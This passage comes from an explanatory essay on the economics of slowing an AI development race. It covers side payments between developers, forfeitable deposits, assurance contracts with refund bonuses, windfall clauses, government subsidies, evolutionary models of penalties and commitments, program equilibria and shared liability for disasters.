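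But those offers do not last. One player can do better by promising to pay the other slightly more than 1 for each contribution, whichever of them makes it. The other player then gains by contributing, but the player who made the promise does not contribute, because that would trigger another payment. The promiser ends up with almost 3 and the other player with almost nothing. Each player uses its promises to steer the result in its own favour, and a promise to pay the other player for one's own contribution can serve as a commitment not to contribute.

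A and B would each most like to pay the other to be Safe and then race alone. Being Safe while A races costs B 2, so A could pay B just over 2 and keep almost 7. B could pay A about 4 and keep almost 5. Jackson and Wilkie proved that a deal between two players can last only if it gives each of them at least what it could get if it were the only one making offers.

A therefore requires 7 and B requires 5. Joint restraint gives them 13 to divide, which is 1 more than they require together, but the payment must now be between 2 and 3 instead of between 1 and 5. Payments in this narrower range also pass Jackson and Wilkie's full test, which takes into account the promises needed to hold the deal together. The Nash payment of 3 is at the top of the range. If racing alone were worth 11 to A instead of 9, A would require 9, and the two requirements would add up to 14, more than the 13 available.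 No deal for joint restraint would then last, even though joint restraint would still give the highest combined payoff.

A third party can make a promise harder to cancel. If A promises to pay B 20 if A races, B can cancel the promise by offering to return the 20. But if A promises 20 to each of two others, either of them would have to pay A 40 to cancel the promise and would receive only 20. Jackson and Wilkie showed that with three or more players, binding offers can support any outcome that everyone likes at least as much as some existing equilibrium. A neutral outsider who holds deposits is enough to turn a two-player game into a three-player one. This result suits evenly matched developers who already prefer joint restraint to a race. It does not directly cover A and B, because A prefers the race unless B pays.

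The same contracts can harm the public. Jackson and Wilkie found that two firms competing on price could use side payments to keep the price at the monopoly level, which maximizes their combined profit at their customers' expense. A contract between developers to slow down could also hide a cartel, so competition authorities would have reason to examine it.

### Small pledges over many rounds

According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players who make binding offers in turn can sustain more efficient outcomes of a certain type than players who make them simultaneously. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that limiting the size of each offer restores efficiency much more generally.

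In their procedure, players build up pledges over many rounds. In each round, every player can add a small amount, up to a fixed cap, to what it will give up in each possible outcome. It can pledge to pay the money to another player or to destroy it. Every pledge is public and binding. The players then vote on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes no, pledging ends and everyone chooses what to do, with all pledges made so far in force.

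With a cap of 0.5, A and B could reach the Nash payment in eight rounds. B gradually pledges to pay A 3 units if both are Safe, and to destroy 4 units of its own money if it races while A is Safe. A pledges to destroy 1 unit if it races while B is Safe. These pledges give the following payoffs, with A's first.

| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 8, 5 | 2, 5 |
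| **A chooses Fast** | 8, 1 | 6, 3 |

If one developer is Safe, the other no longer gains by racing, and would lose by racing if the pledges were slightly larger. Neither developer has to destroy any money as long as both keep to the deal.

The cap prevents the manipulation that Jackson and Wilkie described. Suppose B used the first round to pledge 0.5 to A for being Safe while B raced. A would get 2.5 by accepting and 6 by racing too, so it would vote to stop. Both would then race, and B would get 3 instead of the 5 it could have had. No single pledge is large enough to change what happens when talks break down, so each player has reason to follow the plan.

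Geffner and colleagues proved that this works for any number of players. If a division of the highest possible combined payoff makes every player strictly better off than in some existing equilibrium, the procedure has an equilibrium that produces that division, provided the cap is small enough. For A and B, every payment strictly between 1 and 5 becomes possible again.

The proof requires the original equilibrium to survive small changes in the payoffs, which most equilibria do. In one counterexample, two players start with 5 each, but one can destroy that equilibrium with its first small pledge, which gets it at least 9 and leaves the other with 2. The procedure also assumes that the players know all the payoffs, that somebody enforces the pledges and the cap, and that everyone can see afterwards who raced. It takes more rounds when the cap is smaller.

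Even when all these assumptions hold, the players may not reach the good outcome, because racing is still an equilibrium in the table above and they may disagree about how to divide the gain. Geffner and colleagues suggest that players agree in advance on a default, such as an equal split, and argue that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests align.

They also consider a simpler safeguard, a final vote in which any player can cancel all the pledges. It would achieve almost the same results, but they find it unrealistic because it lets players nullify one another's binding contracts. Developers might get similar protection from an ordinary contract that binds nobody until everyone has signed, provided it also rules out separate promises.

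### When only A knows what slowing down costs

So far we have assumed that A and B know each other's payoffs. In practice, A knows much better than B what a slowdown would cost A, and B knows better than A what it is worth to B. A has an incentive to exaggerate its cost, and B has an incentive to understate its benefit.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation of an object. They proved that if the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless outside money is added. The proof assumes that both sides act strategically and that either can walk away.

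A's restraint can be treated as the object for sale. If A's cost and B's benefit are each equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 billion, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when B's benefit exceeds A's cost by at least $250 million. In one such procedure, both name a price at the same time, and if B's is higher, they make a deal at the average of the two. If the slowdown would cost A $500 million and be worth $700 million to B, then in equilibrium A asks for about $583 million and B offers $550 million. They fail to agree, although a deal would have made them $200 million better off in total.

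The formulas imply that about 44% of worthwhile deals fail this way. These are the least valuable deals, so the parties lose only about 16% of the potential gain. To make every worthwhile deal happen, an outsider would have to contribute about $167 million, which is as much as A and B could expect to gain from perfect bargaining. An outsider would pay that much only if it had its own interest in A's restraint, as a government might.

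Better information can remove the problem. If an audit showed that the slowdown would cost A at most $400 million, and everyone knew that it was worth at least $500 million to B, both would always gain from a price of $450 million. Garratt and Pycia also show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility result depends on how people value money. Two parties can trade efficiently despite hidden information if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has enough effect on what they are willing to pay.

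### Staying out while others pay

With three or more developers, one may refuse to negotiate. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) argues that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages, in which each party first decides whether to take part and those who do then bargain with one another. In the paper's model of a public good, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even a very small cost of negotiating can undermine the efficient result.

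Suppose three developers could fund a joint safety project that costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of them. If all three take part, each gains about 2.7 after paying an equal share. If one stays out, the other two still gain 1 each by funding it, while the one that stays out gains 6 without paying. If two stay out, the project does not go ahead, since no developer would pay 10 for a benefit of 6. When each must decide without knowing what the others will do, each joins with probability 3/8 in the equilibrium where all three behave alike. The project then goes ahead only 32% of the time, although it would create a total gain of 8.

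If the project cost 14, all three would have to contribute, and each would have reason to join if it expected the others to join. Holding out is therefore most tempting for a party when the agreement can go ahead without it.

Being able to exclude those who don't contribute does not always get everyone to contribute. Ellingsen and Paltseva describe two families who want an electricity cable to their island. If they split the cost of a good cable, each gains 8. But if one family refuses, the other buys a cheaper cable alone, and the family that refused then negotiates for access. The family that refused gains 10, while the buyer gains only 5. A developer might likewise refuse to help pay for a shared safety-testing system, expecting to buy access later.

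In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen later used a more general model of contract negotiations and found that the problem arises only with more than two parties. They suggest that collective ownership of important assets can prevent free riding, because an owner who stays out can no longer use those assets as it pleases. For AI, that could mean a jointly owned data centre. An experiment reported in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* confirmed that groups fall short of full efficiency when people can opt out, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted.

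If two leading developers slow down under an agreement, a third faces less danger from their systems and also gets time to catch up. Paying one rival enough to accept may therefore achieve little unless the agreement also covers the others.

### Getting paid for being dangerous

The more a developer would gain from racing, the more others must compensate it for holding back. It therefore has an incentive to seem more determined to race than it is, or to commit to racing before negotiations begin.

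Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. The best combined result is for the first driver to swerve and the second to go straight, which gives them 1 and 2 respectively. If the first goes straight and the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. If they crash, each driver loses 10. Suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. Swerving could then leave the first driver with a loss of 19, which is worse than a crash, so the first driver will go straight whatever the second does. The second must swerve to avoid a crash, so the payment is never made. Compared with the best combined result, the first driver gains 1 and the second loses 2.

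A developer could do something similar by promising its customers large refunds if its next model is late. Slowing down would then really be more expensive, and a rival or government that wanted a slowdown would have to pay more for it. Deryugina and colleagues cite a textbook by Harris and Roach that objects to some Coasean bargains because seemingly voluntary transactions may be coercive.

A funder can reduce this incentive by using a developer's plans from before anyone expected compensation as the baseline for payment. It can also pay every developer the same amount for reaching a given safety standard, so that a reckless developer earns no more than a careful one. Without such rules, payments may encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop, as some payments for cutting pollution have done.

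### Cash, shares and computing power

B could pay A in several ways, and the form of payment affects how A behaves afterwards. Cash is the simplest, but A can spend it on anything, including a faster programme once the agreement ends. B may also be short of cash, since most of its gain from joint restraint comes later.

B could instead give A some of its shares. If B's payoff of 8 under joint restraint were all profit, a 37.5% stake would be worth 3, the same as the Nash payment. The stake would also weaken A's incentive to race. A would normally gain 4 by racing while B was Safe, but with 37.5% of B it would gain only about 1.4, because racing would reduce the value of its shares. Removing the incentive entirely would require a stake of about 57%, which amounts to a takeover. Even the smaller stake would probably concern competition authorities, since rivals that own parts of each other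 have less reason to compete on price or quality. The shares would also not stop B from racing.

Computing power is valuable to any developer, and B could require A to use it only for safety research. This condition is hard to enforce fully because A could then move its own chips from safety research to training.

A leader might also compensate a rival with technology. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader shares some of its technology with a weaker competitor in exchange for the competitor leaving the race. The leader has an incentive to do this when the two are not too close in capability. Here the leader compensates the follower, the opposite of what happens between A and B.

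### A share of future profits

A promise to share future profits costs a company little today, because nobody knows which company will earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out detailed terms for such a promise. A company would sign before it had any serious prospect of extreme profits, and the share it had to donate would depend on the size of its profits relative to world economic output.

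| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching that level of profit and then paying the same amount every year forever, the promise would have cost it about $649 million in present value, discounted at 10% a year. The drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away about $447 million that year.

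O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause would be legal, even though American law requires managers to act in their company's interest and the clause could mean giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. They reason that courts judge such decisions by what managers could expect at the time and give managers considerable freedom over donations. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion but were worth far less when issued.

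Enforcement is a bigger problem. The proposal warns that a company could escape through loopholes or creative accounting, or could deliberately break its promise. It suggests that careful drafting and monitoring might deal with some of this, but concedes that the clause probably cannot by itself stop a company determined not to pay. A company rich enough to owe a windfall would also be hard to beat in court.

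The clause would do less to slow a race than its terms might suggest. O'Keefe and colleagues designed it to address unemployment and inequality, so the money goes to humanity broadly and not to the developers that lost. In Tan's model, the incentive to race depends on the difference between the payoffs for winning and coming second. A dollar given to the public shrinks that difference by one dollar, while a dollar given to the rival shrinks it by two, because the winner has a dollar less and the rival a dollar more. Tan's optimal share for the rival was 40% in the earlier example, about four times the total share that the company in the 2060 example would give away. To prevent racing, the clause would need higher rates and would have to pay part of the money to rivals. The public might resent a fund that compensates AI companies for losing.

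### When a third party pays

Restraint can be worth having even when the developers have no reason to pay each other for it. If joint restraint were worth only 3.5 to B instead of 8, A and B would have a combined payoff of 8.5 from restraint and 9 from racing, so no payment between them could make both better off. But if restraint were also worth 10 to the public, a government could compensate both developers and still leave the public much better off.

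It is not obvious which developer a government should subsidise. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race, but in a disaster every developer would forfeit the prize and suffer further losses. An important variable, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 2, a 1% improvement in performance makes a system 2% less safe unless the developer spends more on safety.

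If all developers are alike and computing power becomes cheaper for all of them, they buy more of it for both performance and safety. Whether this makes them safer depends on θ. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. Doubling the computing power for both then improves a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 19% when θ is 0.5, but reduces them by about 29% when θ is 2. The dividing line in this case is θ = 1, above which cheaper computing power makes everyone less safe and a tax on chips would do more good than a subsidy.

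A government can make a disaster as unlikely as it wishes by giving a single developer a large enough subsidy. The other developers can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can stop worrying about speed and spend heavily on safety. This assumes the prize for winning is fixed, so a developer that valued greater capability for its own sake might continue to rush. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because it intensifies the competition without ending it.

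With a modest budget, the best recipient depends on how the developers differ.

| How the developers differ | Which one to subsidise |
|---|---|
| One is better at turning computing power into performance | Usually the more productive one, if θ is fairly high |
| One believes that safety is much harder to achieve | The more worried one, if only the winner can cause a disaster |
| One expects to lose more in a disaster | Often the one that expects to lose less |

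Helping the more productive developer widens its lead and reduces the pressure on it to cut corners. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker developer, because a large gap would tempt that developer to neglect safety to catch up. If θ is very high, subsidising nobody can be the safest choice.

The last row of the table is surprising because it favors supporting the developer that fears disaster less, when a government might naturally want to help the one that fears it most. With government support, the less fearful developer feels less pressure to hurry, and the more fearful one will not sacrifice as much safety to keep up. If the support went to the more fearful developer, its rival would respond by taking more risks. Supporting a developer that believes safety is harder to achieve than its rivals do is reliable only if those rivals consider safety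 almost trivial. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many combinations of assumptions, so the patterns are not proven to hold in general.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of this research, concludes that changing the price of computing power is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It recommends making subsidies conditional, for example on passing a safety audit. A follow-up, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, finds that subsidising only safety research works better than subsidising computing power in general. Paying developers that reach a certified level of safety, or penalising those that do not, can be significantly more effective still, both in cost and in results. This is probably because a developer that receives money for safety research can cut its own safety budget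 by a similar amount, whereas a certificate depends on how safe the developer will be once it has the subsidy.

### Tax credits and government purchasing

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes several kinds of reward for safety in the United States, where there is little political support for stricter rules. One is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Hundreds of these drugs won approval in the following decades. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and Arbel argues that the credit worked by changing where they spent the next dollar. He expects a safety credit to have a similar effect when a research director decides which team gets more engineers or chips.

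Arbel would also reward buyers. A business that used a certified AI system might receive a tax credit worth 10% of what it spent, giving certified systems a price advantage. Foreign developers would have the same reason to qualify, just as foreign appliance makers redesigned their products to meet American energy standards. Companies that led on safety could also get priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. For methods that rivals could easily copy, Arbel suggests patents with compulsory licensing at modest rates, so the inventor earns something and everyone else can still use the method. He would add a presidential medal for safety research, since companies and researchers also compete for prestige.

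The most serious objection, which Arbel acknowledges, is that developers could claim the research credit for ordinary capability work. More capable models score better on many safety tests, so safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. Arbel replies that developers already have strong incentives to invest in capabilities, and that elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would make little economic sense and could damage their reputations. But a company could get the subsidy without an elaborate scheme, by relabeling work that it was going to do anyway. Arbel and his co-author, the tax scholar Mirit Eyal, have designed audits to limit such relabeling.

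The research on conditional subsidies suggests that the buyers' credit and the purchasing preference are the more promising proposals, because both reward developers for meeting a safety standard. They also require more demanding certification, because a certifier has to judge whether a system is safe, while an auditor of the research credit only has to judge what counts as safety research. Arbel would begin with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year as methods improve.

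## Making promises binding: conditional pledges, deposits and penalties

A payment can persuade developer A to sign an agreement without giving either side enough reason to keep it. Suppose B pays A the Nash price of 3 whenever A is Safe. The payoffs from the earlier example become:

| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |
| **A chooses Fast** | 9, 1 | 6, 3 |

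If both developers keep the deal, A gets 8 and B gets 5. If only one breaks it, that developer gets more: 9 for A or 6 for B. Fast is still the better choice for each developer whatever the other does, so both race and neither pays the other.

### Forfeitable deposits

Suppose each developer also deposits 1.5 with a neutral third party, which returns the money only to a developer that was Safe.

| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Fast |
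|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 8, 5 | 5, 4.5 |
| **A chooses Fast** | 7.5, 1 | 4.5, 1.5 |

A now does better with Safe whatever B does. B can work out that A will choose Safe, in which case B gets 5 from Safe and 4.5 from Fast. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose Safe, and both developers get their deposits back. Any deposit above 1 has the same effect.

The payment allows the deposit to be this small. Without the payment, A's deposit would have to exceed the 4 that A gains by racing, and A would have no reason to sign anyway. Tan's deposit was twice the cost of a disaster because it had to make the leader account for both rivals' losses, whereas this one only has to exceed what a developer gains by cheating.

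The third party must be able to tell whether a developer was Safe. Suppose inspectors catch a racing developer with probability *q* and wrongly accuse a careful one with probability *f*. A deposit of *d* then keeps both developers to the deal if

(*q* − *f*)*d* > 1.

If inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly accuse one careful developer in ten, the deposit must exceed 2.5. Each careful developer then expects to lose about 0.25 to false accusations, which still leaves both much better off than in a race. If inspectors accuse careful developers as often as reckless ones, no deposit is large enough to deter cheating.

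The agreement therefore has to define Safe by something an inspector can check, such as the number of chips used for training or the result of a test. A developer might meet that definition and still race in some other way. The third party must also hold the money until any hidden work would have been discovered, which could take as long as the time between building a model and releasing it.

Courts must also be willing to enforce the contract. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreed pause in development among the forms of cooperation that American antitrust law may discourage. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could stop developers from signing. Felstead proposes that Congress or regulators specify which safety agreements are lawful.

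### Pledges that depend on other pledges

When many developers are involved, each wants to know that enough others will join before it commits. Suppose ten firms could fund a safety investment that costs 6 and is worth 1 to each of them. No firm would pay for it alone, but each could pledge 0.6 on the condition that all ten do the same. Economists call this an assurance contract. Each firm gains 0.4 if all ten sign. If any firm refuses, the project ends and nobody pays, so no firm can get the benefit without paying.

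Nobody signing is also an equilibrium. If two or more firms refuse, no single firm can make the project succeed by signing. With ten firms and no cost of signing, there are 1,013 equilibria in which the project fails and one in which it succeeds. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) showed that a small cost of signing leaves only two equilibria, in which everyone signs or nobody does. This cost also makes pessimism self-fulfilling, because a firm that expects another to refuse will not sign, which gives the others a reason to refuse too.

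Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made an informal conditional pledge in 2026. According to Lawfare, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every developer made this pledge and waited for the others to slow down first, all of them could keep racing without breaking their word. An assurance contract avoids the wait by having someone count the signatures and bind everyone at the same time.

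*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge for employees. Researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for some months if at least a set number of their peers at every frontier developer promised the same. A website would publish running totals but keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Secrecy reduces the risk of signing, and that risk is why one researcher's refusal leads others to refuse. The organisers would have to verify where people work without alerting their employers, a problem the proposal does not solve. Participants might lose their jobs, and some foreign researchers in the United States would then have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor.

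### Paying people who sign if the pledge fails

Tabarrok's solution to self-fulfilling pessimism is a refund bonus. An organiser promises that if too few firms sign, each firm that did gets a small payment. Suppose the bonus is 0.05 in the ten-firm example.

| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |

Signing is now better for each firm, whatever it expects the others to do. All ten sign, the investment goes ahead, and the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to a guarantee for bank depositors, which can prevent a bank run and so never has to pay out. A tiny bonus is enough if it exceeds the cost of signing. A government or a charity could therefore remove the bad equilibrium by putting 0.45 at risk, enough for nine bonuses.

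The result holds only if someone can enforce the contract and the organiser can pay. A profit-seeking organiser would charge each firm just under 1 and keep almost the whole gain of 4, although Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the charge down towards 0.6.

The contract must also require every firm's signature. If seven signatures were enough, each signer would pay about 0.86 and gain 0.14, while a firm that refused would gain 1. Tabarrok found that when firms do not randomise, exactly seven sign in every equilibrium, so the project still goes ahead. But each firm would prefer to be one of the three that don't pay, and the contract doesn't determine which three.

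Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to sell an asset to a project that needed several sellers, and those who held out could earn more. In the second half of the sessions, a bonus raised the number of sales by 35 percent, and projects reached their threshold nearly twice as often. *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, reports another experiment, in which bonuses paid only to early contributors also made fundraising more successful.

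Bonuses can be too generous if firms choose how much to pledge and receive a bonus in proportion to their pledge. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) quotes a theorem showing that the total bonus must not exceed the project's net value, which is 4 in this example. If the total bonus were 5, a firm could pledge slightly less than 0.6, make the project narrowly fail and collect about 0.5, instead of the 0.4 it would gain if the project succeeded.

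A more serious difficulty is that firms may value safety differently and keep their valuations secret. Tabarrok considered a case where each firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With many firms, a profit-seeking organiser does best by requiring about half of them to sign, and the project then succeeds only half the time. His formula implies that an organiser dealing with 100 firms could expect to collect only about 2, before paying for the project, even though the firms would value it at about 50 in total. The essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* likewise concludes that these contracts raise little money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Success becomes much more likely when values are similar, so an organiser would do well to choose safety work that every firm needs about equally.

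### Penalties for everyone, or only for those who promised

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have used several models to study whom to penalise. The models use evolutionary game theory, in which teams tend to copy whatever has worked well for others. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two teams racing for a large prize. A safe team gives up some of its payoff and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team gives up nothing and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability *p*.

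Two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones and keep the prize with probability 1 − *p*. Safety is therefore better for the teams as a group when (1 − *p*)*s* is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

This is not enough to make safety spread, because an unsafe team always beats a safe one to the prize. If half the population is safe, a safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one. Taking speed and risk into account, the safe strategy does better when

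*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The two formulas divide the possible levels of risk into three zones.

| Zone | Better for the teams as a group | What spreads | Risk when *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Unsafe | Unsafe | Below 0.33 |
| Dilemma | Safe | Unsafe | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| High risk | Safe | Safe | Above 0.78 |

A team that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move does not change these boundaries, because one safe round against an unsafe rival leaves it permanently behind. Han and his co-authors therefore let a safe team slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, though doing so also slows the safe team somewhat. These penalties reduce unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone. Severe penalties can work even if they slow the punisher as much as the rival, because the unsafe team wins no prize if the race stops.

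When penalties are easy to impose and effective, they also suppress risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where it benefits the teams. The 2020 paper calls this over-regulation. But "low risk" here includes a 30 percent chance of disaster, and the disaster harms only the team that took the risk. If it also harmed rivals or the public, unsafe development would be worthwhile, and penalties could be excessive, over a smaller range of risk levels.

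In the model, rewarding safe rivals with help that speeds them up does not cause over-regulation. Rewards are usually weaker than penalties in the dilemma zone, because a safe team can accept help without giving any, and teams that do this displace the ones that help. Rewards can work better when they are very effective. If a team gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a safe rival's, the rewarding strategy does better than the unsafe one at any risk above 0.44, while the ordinary safe strategy does so only above 0.78. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

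*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later model in which teams decide before the race whether to commit to safety. A commitment takes effect only if both teams agree. A team that commits and then acts unsafely can be punished, but a team that openly refuses to commit cannot. The most important strategy is to offer a commitment, keep it if the other team commits too, punish a partner that cheats, and race if there is no agreement.

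The result is close to ideal in all three zones. At low risk, most teams refuse to commit and take risks openly. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the teams that offer commitments and punish teams that break them dominate. At higher risk, most teams are safe without any agreement. Commitments work better than penalties alone in much of the dilemma zone because a committed team does not stay safe while an uncommitted rival races ahead. With commitments, regulators also don't need to know which zone the industry is in, which is hard to judge for a new technology.

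If punishment is weak, some teams commit and then act unsafely. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation might help. They get similar results when an outside institution imposes the penalty, such as a regulator enforcing a minimum safety standard that firms had agreed to. These results assume that teams can see who has committed and who has cheated, and the main results cover only two teams at a time.

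### Promises that can read one another

Computer scientists have studied a stricter kind of conditional promise, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, cite a program by the economist Preston McAfee that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, so the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

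A and B could use the same idea by each submitting the instruction "If the other instruction is the same as this one, be Safe and let B pay A 3. Otherwise, be Fast." A would get 8 and B would get 5. If either changed its instruction, the other would race, and the one that changed could do no better than in a joint race. No deposit is necessary, because each instruction controls what its owner does.

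The main difficulty with applying the idea to companies is that their managers can ignore a written instruction. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can read each other perfectly. They suggest that some real commitments come close to this, such as a climate law that takes effect only if other countries pass similar laws, or a smart contract, a program that carries out transactions on a blockchain.

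Conditional promises can also clash. If A's instruction required a payment of 4 and B's allowed only 2, both developers would race. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, no meeting happens and both owners get nothing. The assistants could avoid this by adding a clause that moves the meeting to the third slot if their first choices conflict and both assistants have the clause.

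The clause is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning it leaves nobody worse off, however the players would have behaved without it. Neither owner has to give up its original demand or predict what the other will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, if players believe nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each player has reason to accept a clause that guarantees that player at least the worst payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that worst payoff is 1 for each owner.

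The guarantee is worth nothing to A and B, because the worst efficient deal each would accept gives it only what it already gets from racing, which is 6 for A and 3 for B. They would still have to agree on a price.

### A token game with payments

A and B know that both will race if there is no deal. In other games the default is unclear, and each player may reject a fair compromise because it expects to get the outcome it prefers. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) deals with this by having the players commit to act on the result of a substitute game, which they then play with symbolic moves, or tokens.

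Their main example is a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. For two developers, daring might mean racing, swerving might mean slowing down, and conceding might mean leaving the market. The second player always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by default it doesn't concede. But the outcome (8, 0) has the highest combined payoff, and with payments the players can use it.

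| Token moves (first player, second player) | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays 4 |

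Every new payoff is half the default payoff plus 2.5. Because this rule is the same for both players and all four outcomes, it preserves their incentives. For example, if the other player dares, swerving is better than daring by 10 in the original game and by 5 in the token game. The players should therefore choose their tokens as they would have chosen their real moves. Whatever they choose, neither ends up worse off, and at least one gains.

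The method makes the conflict less destructive but doesn't settle who wins it. A crash must still be possible in the token game. If daring carried no danger there, both players would dare, and a player who had expected to win the original game by daring might refuse to take part.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how widely the method applies by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Tokens alone could produce a safe Pareto improvement in 9.0 percent of the games, and adding payments raised this to 46.3 percent. Most of the increase came from games in which only one player could gain, which made up 33 percent of the total. In those games, the other player would lose nothing by agreeing but would have little reason to make the effort. Payments also make it harder to choose among several possible improvements, because any extra gain for one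 player can come at the other's expense. Random games may also not resemble a race between developers.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider bringing in an outsider. In ordinary Chicken with the same default payoffs, the players could promise never to crash. If both chose the token for daring, they would swerve and pay the outsider 24 in total, which would leave each with the same loss of 9 as a crash. They would sell the right to this payment in advance. If each player chooses the token for daring one time in six, both would choose it one time in 36, so the right would be worth 2/3 to the outsider. The players would split that price and keep it whatever happened.

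In this scheme a payment replaces the crash, so no physical harm occurs. But the players must be able to pay as much as they would have lost in a crash. The outsider must also be unable to influence the players, and they must not learn the price until they have chosen their tokens.

### Shared liability for disasters

Fines and lawsuits have the same limitation, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer could cause $500 billion in damage but can pay only $200 billion, it has no financial reason to take the other $300 billion into account. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers should cover whatever the responsible one cannot pay, each in proportion to its own riskiness. State guaranty funds in the United States similarly make insurers pay the claims of a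 failed competitor.

In this example the other developers would owe $300 billion. If B's share were 40 percent, it would owe $120 billion. If a new safety tool cut the rival's annual chance of such an accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, B's expected bill would fall by $600 million a year, so B could profit from developing the tool and giving it away. B would also be willing to pay its rival more to slow down. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety methods, agreeing on audits and monitoring one another, and suggests an antitrust exemption to allow this.

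One objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is to charge the other developers only after the responsible one has run out of money, so that each developer has as much to lose as it does now. But bankruptcy could itself be dangerous if the failed company was best placed to prevent further harm, or if a less careful company bought its technology. Friedman therefore considers charging the other developers earlier and treating their contributions as loans that the responsible company must repay.

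Friedman also argues that moral hazard already exists, because the public bears any loss that a developer cannot pay. Shifting the loss to rivals at least puts it on companies with the expertise to notice recklessness. But rivals can act only if they can see what the developer is doing and have some way to stop it. The scheme also depends on courts finding the developer liable, because otherwise its rivals owe nothing.

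The formula for dividing the bill is another weakness. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue. These measure a developer's size, so a company that spent heavily on safety would pay no less than an equally large one that did not. To reward caution, the formula would have to include audit results or something similar, which brings back the problem of inspection.

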